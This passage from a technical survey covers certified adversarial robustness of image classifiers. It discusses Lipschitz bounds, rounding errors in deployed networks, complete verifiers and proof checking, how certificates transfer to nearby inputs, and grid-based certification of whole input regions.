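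To construct g, divide the space into cells, one for each input in S, each containing the points closer to its input than to any other input in S. Give each cell the label of its input. Let g be the distance to the nearest boundary between cells with different labels, positive for one class and negative for the other. Then g has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

It remains to show that each x in S is more than ε from every such wall. A point z on a wall is equally close to two inputs in S with different labels, and no other input in S is closer. At least one of the two, call it b, has a different label from x. Since x and b are both certified at ε, they are more than 2ε apart, as the previous section showed. By the triangle inequality, the distances from x to z and from z to b therefore add up to more than 2ε. Since z is at least as close to b as to x, the distance from x to z is more than ε.

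The theorem guarantees very little about an unchecked neighbour, because it covers only the inputs in S. The function g gives any other input the label of the nearest member of S, which may differ from the original network's label. Leino and colleagues also caution that training may not find such a function, and that the computed bound on its Lipschitz constant may be loose.

Leino extended the theorem to all inputs in 2023 and also found a limit to it. In the extended version, any decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce is also the boundary of some Lipschitz function for which the method certifies every input that is robust at ε.

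The running example shows what this means. The function

m′(x1, x2) = min(1 − x1, 1 − x2, (1 − x1 − x2)/√2)

assigns the same label as m to every point, but its constant is 1 instead of √2. At (−0.5, 0) it certifies a radius of 1.0, where m certified 0.707, and it gives the exact radius everywhere in class A. In class B it still falls short near the corners of the boundary. The closest boundary point to (0.4, 2) is the corner (0, 1), at a distance of 1.077, but m′ is −1 there and so certifies only 1.0.

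No function made of flat pieces can remove this error completely, because the points at a fixed distance from a corner form an arc, while the points where such a function takes a fixed value form straight segments. Leino proves that Lipschitz certification therefore cannot be exact across the class of piecewise-linear networks, which includes all ReLU networks. Extra neurons can approximate the arc with many short segments. In one two-dimensional experiment, two hidden neurons could represent an ideal right-angled boundary, but a trained network needed about 200 to certify nearly all the data.

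Leino notes that training rewards this rounding only near training inputs. A new input near a different corner may be just as robust and still get a smaller certificate or none. A small fresh radius at y may therefore reflect how the network represents its boundary rather than where the boundary lies. Leino suggests smooth activation functions as a remedy.

The limits are more severe in ℓ∞. Zhang and colleagues study inputs made of d zeros and ones, labelled by a simple rule such as logical AND. Any two different inputs are at distance 1, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible for all of them. They prove that, for some of these datasets, no network built from norm-bounded layers and coordinate-by-coordinate activations can certify a radius above 1/(2d), which is about 0.0006 for 784 coordinates. Networks that sort their values or take maxima can avoid this limit. Most of the progress with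 ordinary layers has been in ℓ2.

### Networks built around the constant

Since a constant found after ordinary training is usually too large, most current work builds networks with L = 1 from the start. Each layer has a constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. Layers with orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length, keep the product bound from becoming too loose.

Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to impose this. A penalty during training can push each matrix towards orthogonality, though the matrix may not become exactly orthogonal. Alternatively, the designer can train unrestricted parameters and pass them through a formula that always produces a matrix of norm at most 1. Finally, the designer can start with orthogonal matrices and change the training step so that it keeps them orthogonal.

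Even with a small Lipschitz constant, a network with tiny margins gets correct but useless certificates. The training objective therefore has to reward large margins as well as correct labels. Leino and colleagues, for example, add an abstaining class for inputs that the network cannot certify.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used the third option to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Its networks replace convolutions, which are hard to keep orthogonal, with operations that shift parts of the image by one position. The table compares their certified accuracy with that of the best earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison. That network is BRONet (2025) in every row except the last, where it is the older LiResNet. All radii are in ℓ2, and 36/255 is about 0.14.

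| Dataset | Radius | Best earlier network (parameters) | LipNeXt (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 78.3% (68 million) | 81.7% (512 million) |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 54.5% (68 million) | 55.8% (512 million) |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 49.1% (68 million) | 55.2% (512 million) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 29.0% (75 million) | 35.0% (256 million) |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 40.7% (86 million) | 41.2% (2 billion) |
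| ImageNet | 1 | 14.2% (51 million) | 22.4% (2 billion) |

The CIFAR networks were trained with extra images from a generative model, and so was BRONet on ImageNet. LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet without them. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so further gains from data alone will require much more data.

At the smallest radius, the fresh check certifies a correct label for four in five CIFAR-10 test images. On ImageNet at radius 1, it certifies a correct label for less than a quarter of the images. The network trained for that radius classifies only 41.0% of them correctly even without an attacker. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing are the two leading approaches to certified ℓ2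 robustness.

This approach mostly doesn't work for transformers, the design behind language models and many image models. Their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another, so the slope grows without limit as the input grows, and there is no global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues describe several modified attention layers that do have one, but they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

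### Rounding and the network that actually runs

The Lipschitz argument assumes exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Suppose rounding turns every score into a multiple of 0.001. Two inputs a billionth apart can fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold, so their scores differ by 0.001 and the slope between them is a million. Bringing the inputs closer together makes the slope steeper, so no finite L is valid for the executed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows more generally that a verifier that is sound for the exact network may not be sound for the deployed one, because the order and precision of the deployed network's operations can change its outputs.

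Murray's solution is to keep the constant of the exact network and add a separate allowance for rounding. Let m̂ be the margin that the computer reports and m the exact margin. To certify y at radius ε, compare it with any z in the ball around it:

m̂(z) ≥ m(z) − E_ball ≥ m(y) − Lε − E_ball ≥ m̂(y) − E_centre − Lε − E_ball.

E_centre bounds the rounding error in the margin at y, and E_ball bounds it at every z in the ball. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz step is valid only between exact margins. We therefore have to bound the exact margin at y using the reported one before that step, and bound the reported margin at z using the exact one after it.

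The resulting theorem, from 2026, requires

m̂(y) − Lε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0

for every rival class, along with a check that no number in the calculation becomes too large for its format. The executed network then gives the same label to every input in the ball that its number format can represent. L can be global, or local as long as it is valid throughout the ball.

Murray computes the allowances layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most roughly its spectral norm, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. That size depends on the norm of the whole input as well as on ε, so the allowances affect large inputs with small radii the most.

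In tests on six networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, allowing for rounding error reduced the certified share of test images most on the CIFAR-10 network, where it fell from 46.1% to 18.9% at radius 0.141. The other five networks lost between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 network, the average rounding allowance was 1.09 times the average Lipschitz term Lε, so the margin required for a certificate more than doubled on average. For a network of the same architecture that recognises handwritten characters, the ratio was only 0.08, and the certified share fell from 86.2% to 85.0%.

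Much of the CIFAR-10 loss comes from using worst-case bounds on rounding error rather than from the rounding itself. Murray raised the certified share to 33.0% by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference. This tighter check requires a second run at each input, so it suits testing before release better than certifying inputs as they arrive.

Ignoring rounding seems to do little harm in networks trained in the usual way. Murray found false certificates from the Dafny-verified certifier on three such networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search of ordinary 8-bit images found none at the standard radii.

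The risk is greater if the network comes from an untrusted source. Murray added a bias of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the next layer. Biases do not affect slopes, so the Lipschitz constants stayed the same, and test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large intermediate values increased the rounding errors about a millionfold. The Dafny-verified certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that distance that the network labelled differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 such cases, or 7.9% of its certificates. Murray's own check certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii.

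Low-precision arithmetic is harder to deal with. In the 16-bit format float16, Murray's method certified no inputs. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, another 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

Neither certifier covers every source of error. Tobler and colleagues have a proof about their certifier's code, but it assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray has machine-checked proofs that account for rounding in the network, but the Python program that applies them is unverified and handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

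Transferring a certificate requires no further allowance for rounding. If Murray's theorem certifies x at radius ε, that certificate already covers every representable input within ε − d of y. A fresh certificate at y may cover a larger radius, but it must account for both error terms again.

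## What a complete verifier's answer leaves unproved at the neighbour

If a complete verifier certifies x at radius ε, the certificate transfers to any neighbour at distance d < ε with radius ε − d, just as any other certificate would. People often conclude otherwise because a complete verifier's answer covers only one ball, whereas a Lipschitz constant, once computed, can certify inputs anywhere.

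A yes at ε for x proves robustness on that smaller ball around the neighbour, but does not give the neighbour a radius of ε. In the running example, under the ℓ∞ norm that most verifiers use, the origin passes at ε = 0.4. The neighbour y = (0.15, 0.15) has a transferred radius of 0.25 and an exact radius of 0.35, so at ε = 0.4 the verifier would return a counterexample for y, such as (0.55, 0.55), where m = −0.1.

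The answer also gives no constant that could be used at other inputs. Suppose an engineer adds a third neuron to the running example, so that the score difference becomes m(x1, x2) − 1000 × ReLU(x1 − 0.4). The new neuron stays off throughout the square of half-width 0.4 around the origin, so a verifier answers yes at the origin for both networks. But at (0.4, 0), on the edge of that square, the exact radius is 0.3 in the original network and about 0.0006 in the altered one.

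### How much of the neighbour's ball the verifier checked

Suppose y differs from x by s in every coordinate. In each coordinate, the two ℓ∞ balls are intervals of length 2ε, and they share a stretch of length 2ε − s. Multiplying over n coordinates gives the share of y's ball that lies inside x's ball:

(1 − s/2ε)ⁿ, for s up to 2ε.

Suppose x is a 28 by 28 image and its neighbour y is the same image with every pixel brighter by 0.01. A verifier that has checked the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε = 0.1 around x has checked only 0.95⁷⁸⁴, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, of the volume of the same-sized ball around y. A proof that y is robust at ε = 0.1 would have to cover that whole ball.

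Yet the transferred radius at y is 0.09, 90% of the original. A ball of radius 0.09 has only about 10⁻³⁶ of the volume of a ball of radius 0.1, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. But a certificate of radius 0.09 still protects against every attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.09.

Overlap is therefore a poor measure of safety. If y differs from x by 0.01 in a single pixel, the overlap is 95% and the transferred radius is again 0.09. A counterexample could still lie in the remaining 5%, so y has no proof at 0.1 here either.

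### How the verifier builds its proof

A complete verifier first writes the ball as a lower and an upper limit on each input coordinate. It uses these limits to compute an interval that contains each ReLU's input throughout the ball. A neuron whose interval is entirely positive passes its input on unchanged, and one whose interval is entirely negative outputs zero, so both are linear inside the ball. Neurons whose intervals include both signs are called unstable, and they make the problem hard.

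The verifier first replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it. For a ReLU whose input t ranges from l to u, Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the upper line as u(t − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range. The lower line is λt, with a slope λ between 0 and 1 that the verifier can adjust. Combining these lines through all the layers gives a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete.

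Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable neuron and treats the cases where it is on and off separately. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. Repeating this produces a tree of cases, in a procedure called branch and bound. A branch ends when the verifier shows that it contains no counterexample. Some tools do this by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear constraints. α,β-CROWN instead builds the on and off conditions into its bound calculation, which lets a graphics processor handle thousands of branches at once. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

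### Which steps assume the original ball

Reusing the old lines at a neighbour can produce a false proof. In the running example, the inputs to the two neurons are x1 and x2. In the ball of radius 0.4 around the origin, each ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so the upper line is (t + 0.4)/2. The lines give m ≥ 0.2, which is correct. The ball of the same radius around (0.15, 0.15) extends to 0.55 in each coordinate. At 0.55, the old line gives 0.475, which is less than the ReLU's value of 0.55. Keeping the old lines would therefore give m ≥ 0.05 and certify the ball, although m falls to −0.1 at (0.55, 0.55).

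The table sorts the parts of the proof by whether they depend on the ball.

| Part of the proof | Depends on the ball? | Use at a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equations of the network | No | Valid unchanged |
| Splits of neurons into on and off | No | Still cover every input |
| Interval for each neuron | Yes | Recompute |
| Neurons treated as always on or always off | Yes | Check against the new intervals |
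| Lines around unstable neurons | Yes | Recompute |
| Learned conflicts | Yes | Valid if the new region lies inside the old one |
| Contradiction at the end of each branch | Yes | Check against the new limits |

A learned conflict is a combination of on and off neuron states that the verifier has shown to be impossible for any counterexample in its region. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that conflicts remain valid when the new region lies inside the original and the condition on the output is the same or stricter. A ball of equal radius around a different centre never lies inside the original ball, so the verifier cannot safely reuse the conflicts for a neighbour at the same ε.

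### What a machine-checkable proof adds

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out, but a claim that no counterexample exists requires more elaborate evidence. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, modified the complete verifier Marabou to write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends with a list of numbers that the checker uses to combine the network's equations into one that contradicts the stated limits. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, producing these proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking one was usually much faster than answering the original query.

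Their worked example shows where the limits enter. The network computes ReLU(x1 − x2), multiplies the result by −2 and applies a second ReLU to give the output. The query asks whether any input with x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1 gives an output between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof has three branches:

- With the first neuron off, x1 − x2 would have to be at most 0, but the input limits make it at least 2 − 1 = 1.
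- With the first neuron on and the second off, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- With both on, −2(x1 − x2) would have to be at least 0, but the input limits make it at most −2.

Only the middle branch does not depend on the input limits. If the box moves by 0.4 in the least favourable direction, x1 is at least 1.6 and x2 is at most 1.4. The same combinations of equations still give contradictions, so a checker could accept the old tree with the new limits. If the box moves by 0.6, the first and last branches no longer give contradictions, and the old proof fails. The claim is still true because this network outputs 0 for every input, so a proof's failure at a neighbour does not show that the neighbour is fragile.

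Larger proofs also contain lemmas, which are tighter limits that the verifier deduced during its search. According to *PICID* (2025), a lemma applies only in the part of the tree below the point where the verifier learned it. A lemma deduced from the old input limits must also be derived again before anyone can use it at a neighbour.

A checked proof establishes that the listed equations have no solution within the listed limits, even if the verifier that produced it has bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) also certifies the checker, but its theorem still assumes fixed lower and upper limits. Neither kind of proof covers inputs outside those limits or shows that the equations match the network later deployed. Such proofs are also far from standard. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them for yes answers as a longer-term goal for the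 verification competition.

### Reusing results at the neighbour

If a counterexample z has a different label from y, the exact radius at y is at most the distance from y to z, whichever ball the verifier was searching when it found z. For example, the counterexample (0.55, 0.55) limits the exact radius to 0.4 at (0.15, 0.15) and to 0.8 at (−0.25, −0.25). Running the network at a few more points on the line from y to z can lower this limit. Here, that would locate the boundary at (0.5, 0.5) and lower the limits to 0.35 and 0.75, which are the exact radii at the two points.

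Some verifiers also compute how close the network came to failing. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, formulate the query as a search for the largest lead that any rival class attains over the correct one in the ball. If that lead is negative, the network is robust, and the lead's absolute value is the smallest margin in the ball, μ. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant L, the certificate at x extends to every distance below ε + μ/L. Any input less than μ/L outside the ball is that close to some point in the ball, where the margin is at least μ. The margin falls by less than μ between the two, so it is still positive at the input. In the running example, μ = 0.2 and L = 2, which extends the radius at the origin from 0.4 to 0.5 and the transferred radius at (0.15, 0.15) from 0.25 to 0.35. Both new radii are exact.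 A proven lower bound on μ is also valid but may give a smaller extension.

As shown earlier, the exact radius at x determines the neighbour's radius to within d, but finding the radius at x by repeated halving takes a series of queries. Narrowing the interval from a width of 0.4 to 0.001 takes nine queries. In the digit experiment by Elsaleh and colleagues, the search took an average of 315.6 seconds per image. Reusing conflicts from queries at larger radii in queries at smaller ones reduced the average to 233.5 seconds.

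By the same rule, a verifier could share conflicts with a neighbour by querying a larger ball. A ball of radius ε + d around x contains the whole ball of radius ε around y. If x and y have the same label, conflicts from a query on the larger ball remain valid for y, even if that query timed out. Elsaleh and colleagues tested similar reuse on 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller. Whenever a query timed out, they cut its region in two and passed its conflicts to both halves. Average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

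### Starting the next search from the last one

A warm start uses an old search to guide a new one. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves the cases at the ends of one search tree and starts the next, slightly different query from them. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) does something similar after the network changes. The approach is also sound for a neighbour if the verifier recomputes the bounds in every saved case, because the on and off cases together still cover every input. But starting from the saved tree can waste time if the new ball needs different splits.

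Bosman and colleagues tried warm starts from one digit image to another, with the network and ε unchanged. Average verification times on three small networks fell from 1,333 to 218 seconds, from 1,635 to 295 and from 1,804 to 65. Of the 231 queries, 150 finished sooner and 30 took longer. The 150 included 52 that had previously reached the one-hour limit. These were separate test images, so close neighbours might benefit more.

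State-of-the-art verifiers might benefit less from reuse. The experiments used SYMPHONY, a general-purpose solver that Bosman and colleagues do not consider state of the art for this task, and left out the bound calculations that modern tools rely on. Reuse can also slow the search. On one network, when queries at different radii around the same image both had counterexamples, warm-starting one from the other raised the average time from 142 to 731 seconds.

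### One query for both balls

An engineer who knows y in advance can ask the verifier about a box that contains both balls. The smallest such box is centred halfway between x and y, and its half-width in each coordinate is ε plus half the distance between x and y in that coordinate. If y is x with every pixel brighter by 0.01, and ε is 0.1, the box is a cube of half-width 0.105, only slightly wider than either ball. A yes from the verifier certifies x, y and every input on the line segment between them at radius 0.1.

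A counterexample in the box may lie outside both balls. In the running example, the balls of radius 0.4 around (0.4, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.4) both belong to class A. The smallest box around them also contains (0.8, 0.8), which belongs to class B. The competition's query format allows several boxes in one query, so the verifier can check the two balls without checking the rest of the larger box.

### What a new query costs

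The alternative is to run a new query at y. The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, performed on five sets of queries reported by Ladner and colleagues. "Settled" means it returned a proof or a counterexample in time.

| Queries | Networks | Time limit per query | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 116 s | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 88.5% |
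| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10, robustly trained, and Tiny-ImageNet | Six convolutional networks | 360 s on average | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters | 100 s | 61.5% |

Verifiers have improved a lot on the collision-avoidance queries. When researchers first posed them, runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the winner settled many of the queries in about two seconds. The image queries are harder than average because the organisers or proposers left out many easy cases or deliberately included difficult ones.

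A few difficult queries can take up most of the total computing time. In the trial of 60,000 queries described in the first section, only 5% reached the 1,000-second limit, but together those used about 830 hours.

The time also depends on how close ε is to the exact radius. Bosman and colleagues concentrated their queries around the radius where the answer changes from yes to no, and 474 of about 800 reached the one-hour limit without an answer. Repeated halving approaches that radius, so its last queries tend to be the slowest. An engineer who needs only a modest radius at y can save time by querying that radius directly.

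## Checking whether untested inputs lie within reach

Subtracting a distance takes far less computation than running a new query, but it gives a guarantee only if the new input lies inside an already certified ball. An engineer can find out how often that happens by measuring distances, without running the network.

When there are several certified inputs, a new input y gets the largest of their transferred radii. If all the certified radii are equal, only the nearest certified input matters. Otherwise, a more distant one may be more useful. For example, y lies inside a ball of radius 0.2 centred 0.15 away but outside a ball of radius 0.05 centred 0.1 away. The coverage of the certificates is the share of new inputs that fall inside at least one ball.

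The distances have to be measured in the certificate's norm, and the new inputs should come from the same source as those the network will receive in deployment. Comparing the 10,000 test images of MNIST with its 60,000 training images requires 600 million distances, which a graphics processor can compute in minutes.

### How far apart real images are

For handwritten digits, coverage is zero at the radii verifiers usually check. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2023) gives the example of a test image of a 1 whose closest training image is 0.5294 away in ℓ∞, so at least one pixel differs by 135 of the 255 brightness steps. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, less than a tenth of this distance.

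Geng and colleagues measured the distance between every two MNIST images with the same label. In each class, even the closest pair was well over 0.05 apart. Images with different labels are further apart still, so a ball of radius 0.05 around one MNIST image never contains another. Geng and colleagues therefore put the share of test images covered by balls around training images at 0%, and propose certifying patterns of active neurons instead. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* reports that the closest two images in the test set are 0.33 apart and that most images are much further from their nearest neighbour.

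These distances are large because a small movement of the pen changes some pixels completely. Suppose a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall with sharp edges shifts sideways by one pixel, which a person might not notice. One column of 20 pixels goes from black to white and another from white to black, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is √40, or about 6.3.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far each colour photograph is from the nearest one with a different label. Between CIFAR-10 test and training images, the smallest such distance is 0.220 in ℓ∞, seven times the usual radius of 8/255, or 0.031. Images with the same label could be much closer.

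Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* that the nearest training image in ℓ∞ distance shares the test image's class for only 18.23% of CIFAR-10 test images. For the other 81.77%, the nearest training image belongs to another class, so every training image is at least 0.220 away. Even if all 50,000 training images had certificates of radius 0.031, the certified balls would contain none of these test images.

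The same argument works for other datasets and norms:

| Dataset and norm | Radius | Test images whose nearest training image has another label | Minimum distance from these to any training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 21.1% | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 81.8% | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 78.9% | 0.224 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.42 | 64.5% | 2.84 |

The ℓ∞ radii are the ones Yang and colleagues list as typical of robustness experiments, and the ℓ2 radius is the largest that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. For Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes, Park and colleagues give the smallest distance between classes as 0.271 rather than 0.224, so the table uses the lower figure. The argument gives no distance for test images whose nearest training image has the right label, so the true coverage could be anywhere between zero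 and the remaining share.

Some recent ℓ2 certificates have larger radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 12.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0, which is still less than 2.84.

Near-duplicates are the main exception. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found that 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images have a duplicate in the training set or elsewhere in the test set, though none is an exact copy. Many come from the same photograph with different colours, scaling or position, so Barz and Denzler searched for them by comparing a neural network's internal features instead of pixels.

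Whether a certificate covers an altered copy of the input depends on the change and the norm. A slightly brighter copy can lie inside an ℓ∞ ball but outside an ℓ2 ball, as the brightened image did in the earlier example. A copy shifted by one pixel will usually lie outside both.

Networks still classify these copies well. Barz and Denzler trained a ResNet-110 that made no errors on the test images with duplicates in the training set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set. An input outside every certified ball may therefore still be easy to classify.

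For some certificates, the ball should contain no real images. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) certifies that a network has low confidence throughout large balls around images of random noise, so a real photograph in such a ball would also get low confidence. The paper reports that none of the 200 balls checked for each dataset contained a training or test image.

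### Why larger certificates do not close the gap

A better verifier can raise the certified radius only as far as the exact radius. In the example from Geng and colleagues, an image that the network mistakes for an 8 lies 0.2 from the training image, so any valid certificate there has a radius below 0.2. Covering the test image would take a radius of at least 0.5294. No verifier can validly certify that radius, however long it runs, because the misclassified image lies within it.

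Counterexamples are often much closer than this in colour photographs. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks, four of them trained for robustness. Within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 (about 0.031), the four robustly trained networks misclassified 73% to 92% of test images, including images they misclassified without an attack. The ordinarily trained network misclassified 100%, to the nearest per cent. So nearly every image it classified correctly had a counterexample within 0.031, while most test images are at least 0.220 from the nearest training image.

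A more robust network would have larger exact radii, but the correct labels limit how large they can be. As shown earlier, two certified inputs with different labels must be further apart than the sum of their radii. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot have a certified radius of 0.106 or more at both. Even if every training image had a radius just under 0.106, the balls would miss the same 81.77% of test images.

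On MNIST, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so a radius shared by all training images must be less than 0.369. That is also too small to cover the test image at 0.5294. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier that compares an input's distances to the nearest example of each class reaches this limit at every data point, but they find that existing training methods fall well short of it. Individual images far from any other class could have larger radii, but only if the network is unusually stable around them.

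Certificates for digit classifiers have come closest to reaching from one test image to another. If one of the two test images that are 0.33 apart had a certificate of radius 0.4, like those of the network that Tramèr and colleagues studied, it would cover the other with a transferred radius of 0.07. But the correct label can change within 0.4 of an image, and most test images have no neighbour that close.

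### Neighbours that certified balls do cover

Transfer is useful when y is a slightly altered copy of x, or when the inputs have so few coordinates that a sample can cover the space.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives sensor noise as one reason to verify local robustness. Suppose a fixed camera takes two 32 by 32 colour pictures of a still scene, and each of the 3,072 values in each picture has independent noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step out of 255. The difference between the pictures then has a standard deviation of √2 steps per value, so with values scaled from 0 to 1, their ℓ2 distance is about √3072 × √2/255, or 0.307. If the first picture has a certified radius of 108/255, or 0.424, its certificate also guarantees the same prediction within about 0.117 of the second. If the first has a certified radius of only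 36/255, or 0.141, the second lies outside the certified ball.

The transferred radius matters here if an attacker might alter the second picture further. Random noise alone is less of a threat because, as Brau and colleagues point out, it rarely produces an adversarial perturbation unless the perturbation is large. A noisy copy just outside the ball will usually keep its label, though the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

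Larger images are harder to cover in ℓ2 because the noise in every pixel adds to the distance. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, the same noise puts the two pictures about 2.15 apart, outside a ball of radius 1. The ℓ∞ distance grows only from roughly 5 steps to between 6 and 7. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255, or 8 steps, would cover both image sizes, but the usual radius for Restricted ImageNet is 0.005, little more than one step. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that the ℓ∞ radii from randomised smoothing are inherently small, so that method is of limited help.

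Rounding the input is easier to handle because it can change each value by only a limited amount. Suppose someone certifies a processed picture and then saves it with 8 bits per value. Each value moves to the nearest multiple of 1/255, a change of at most 0.5/255. Risse and colleagues trace the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to these 1/255 steps. An ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 therefore leaves a transferred radius of at least 1.5/255 at any picture saved this way.

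Rounding pixel values to the nearest 1/255 moves a CIFAR-10 picture by an ℓ2 distance of at most √3072 × 0.5/255, or 0.109. A certified radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, covers that and leaves at least 0.032 for other changes. The same radius is too small for a 224 by 224 picture, which rounding typically moves by about 0.44.

When inputs have few coordinates, even those that are not copies of one another can be close enough for a certificate at one to cover the other. Geng and colleagues describe a small network whose input has two coordinates, each between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1. The network returns 1 if one coordinate is low and the other high, and 0 otherwise. It is robust at (0.06, 0.06) within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.04. The new input (0.08, 0.05) is 0.02 away, so its transferred radius is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02.

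Suppose 1,000 certified inputs, all with radius 0.04, are spread uniformly at random over the allowed values. Away from the edges, a new input lies inside about 18 of their balls on average. The nearest centre is typically about 0.008 away, which leaves a transferred radius of about 0.032. Even in a corner, the chance that no ball covers the new input is about 1%. With ten such coordinates instead of two, the average number of balls containing a new input would fall to about 0.000002.

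## Certifying a whole region of the input space

Certificates at test images seldom cover new images, so an engineer might instead choose a region in advance and prove that the network gives every input in it the same label. The proof then covers any new input in the region, even if no nearby input has its own certificate.

### Covering a region with a grid

The simplest method divides the region into equal cubic cells and checks the centre of each one. The cells fit together without gaps, and each is an ℓ∞ ball around its centre. Let ε be the half-width of each cell and L a Lipschitz constant of the margin in ℓ∞. No input in a cell is more than ε from the centre, so the margin can fall by at most Lε within the cell. The cell is therefore certified if the margin at its centre is greater than Lε. If every cell is certified, a finite number of forward passes is enough to establish the label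 of every input in the region.

Two neighbouring cells share a face, so if both pass they must have the same label. A connected region in which every cell passes therefore has a single label.

An input near the edge of a passing cell has a guaranteed label, but an attacker may be able to change that label with a small perturbation. The margin at the centre must exceed L(ε + ρ) to guarantee every input in the cell a robust ball of radius ρ.

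The difficulty is the number of cells. A unit cube with n coordinates takes 1/(2ε) cells along each axis, so the total is

(1/2ε)ⁿ.

Covering the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ with certified ℓ∞ balls of radius ε takes at least (1/(2ε))ᵈ balls, however they are arranged, because their volumes have to add up to at least the volume of the cube. For five inputs and ε = 0.05 that is 10⁵ balls, which a computer can check in seconds. For the 784 pixels of a digit image and ε = 0.1 it is 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

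Even with larger balls, covering the whole cube takes too many. Any ball with a radius below 0.5 contains at most one corner of the cube, so at least one ball is needed per corner. The corners are the images in which every pixel is either fully black or fully white, and there are 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10²³⁶.

### The strip that never passes

A cell that touches the decision boundary contains a point where the margin is zero, so the margin at its centre is at most Lε and the cell fails. Replacing the Lipschitz bound L with a complete verifier would not help if the boundary cuts through the cell, because the cell then contains inputs with different labels and no valid certificate for it exists.

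In the running example, L is 2 in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the results for the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, with each cell allowed to pass for either class.

| Cells | Half-width ε | Cells that fail | Share of the square left uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 18 | 28% |
| 256 | 0.0625 | 38 | 15% |
| 1,024 | 0.03125 | 78 | 8% |

Halving the cell width roughly halves the area of the uncertified strip and doubles the number of failing cells, but the strip never disappears. Every input in the strip has a margin of at most 2Lε, because any input with a larger margin lies in a cell that passes.

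### Splitting only where necessary

A uniform grid uses as many cells deep inside a class as it does near the boundary. Adaptive splitting starts with the whole region as one box and follows these steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the box.
2. If the bound is positive, accept the box.
3. Otherwise, search the box for an input with a different label. If there is one, report it as a counterexample and stop.
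4. If the search finds nothing, cut the box into smaller boxes and return to step 1 with each of them.

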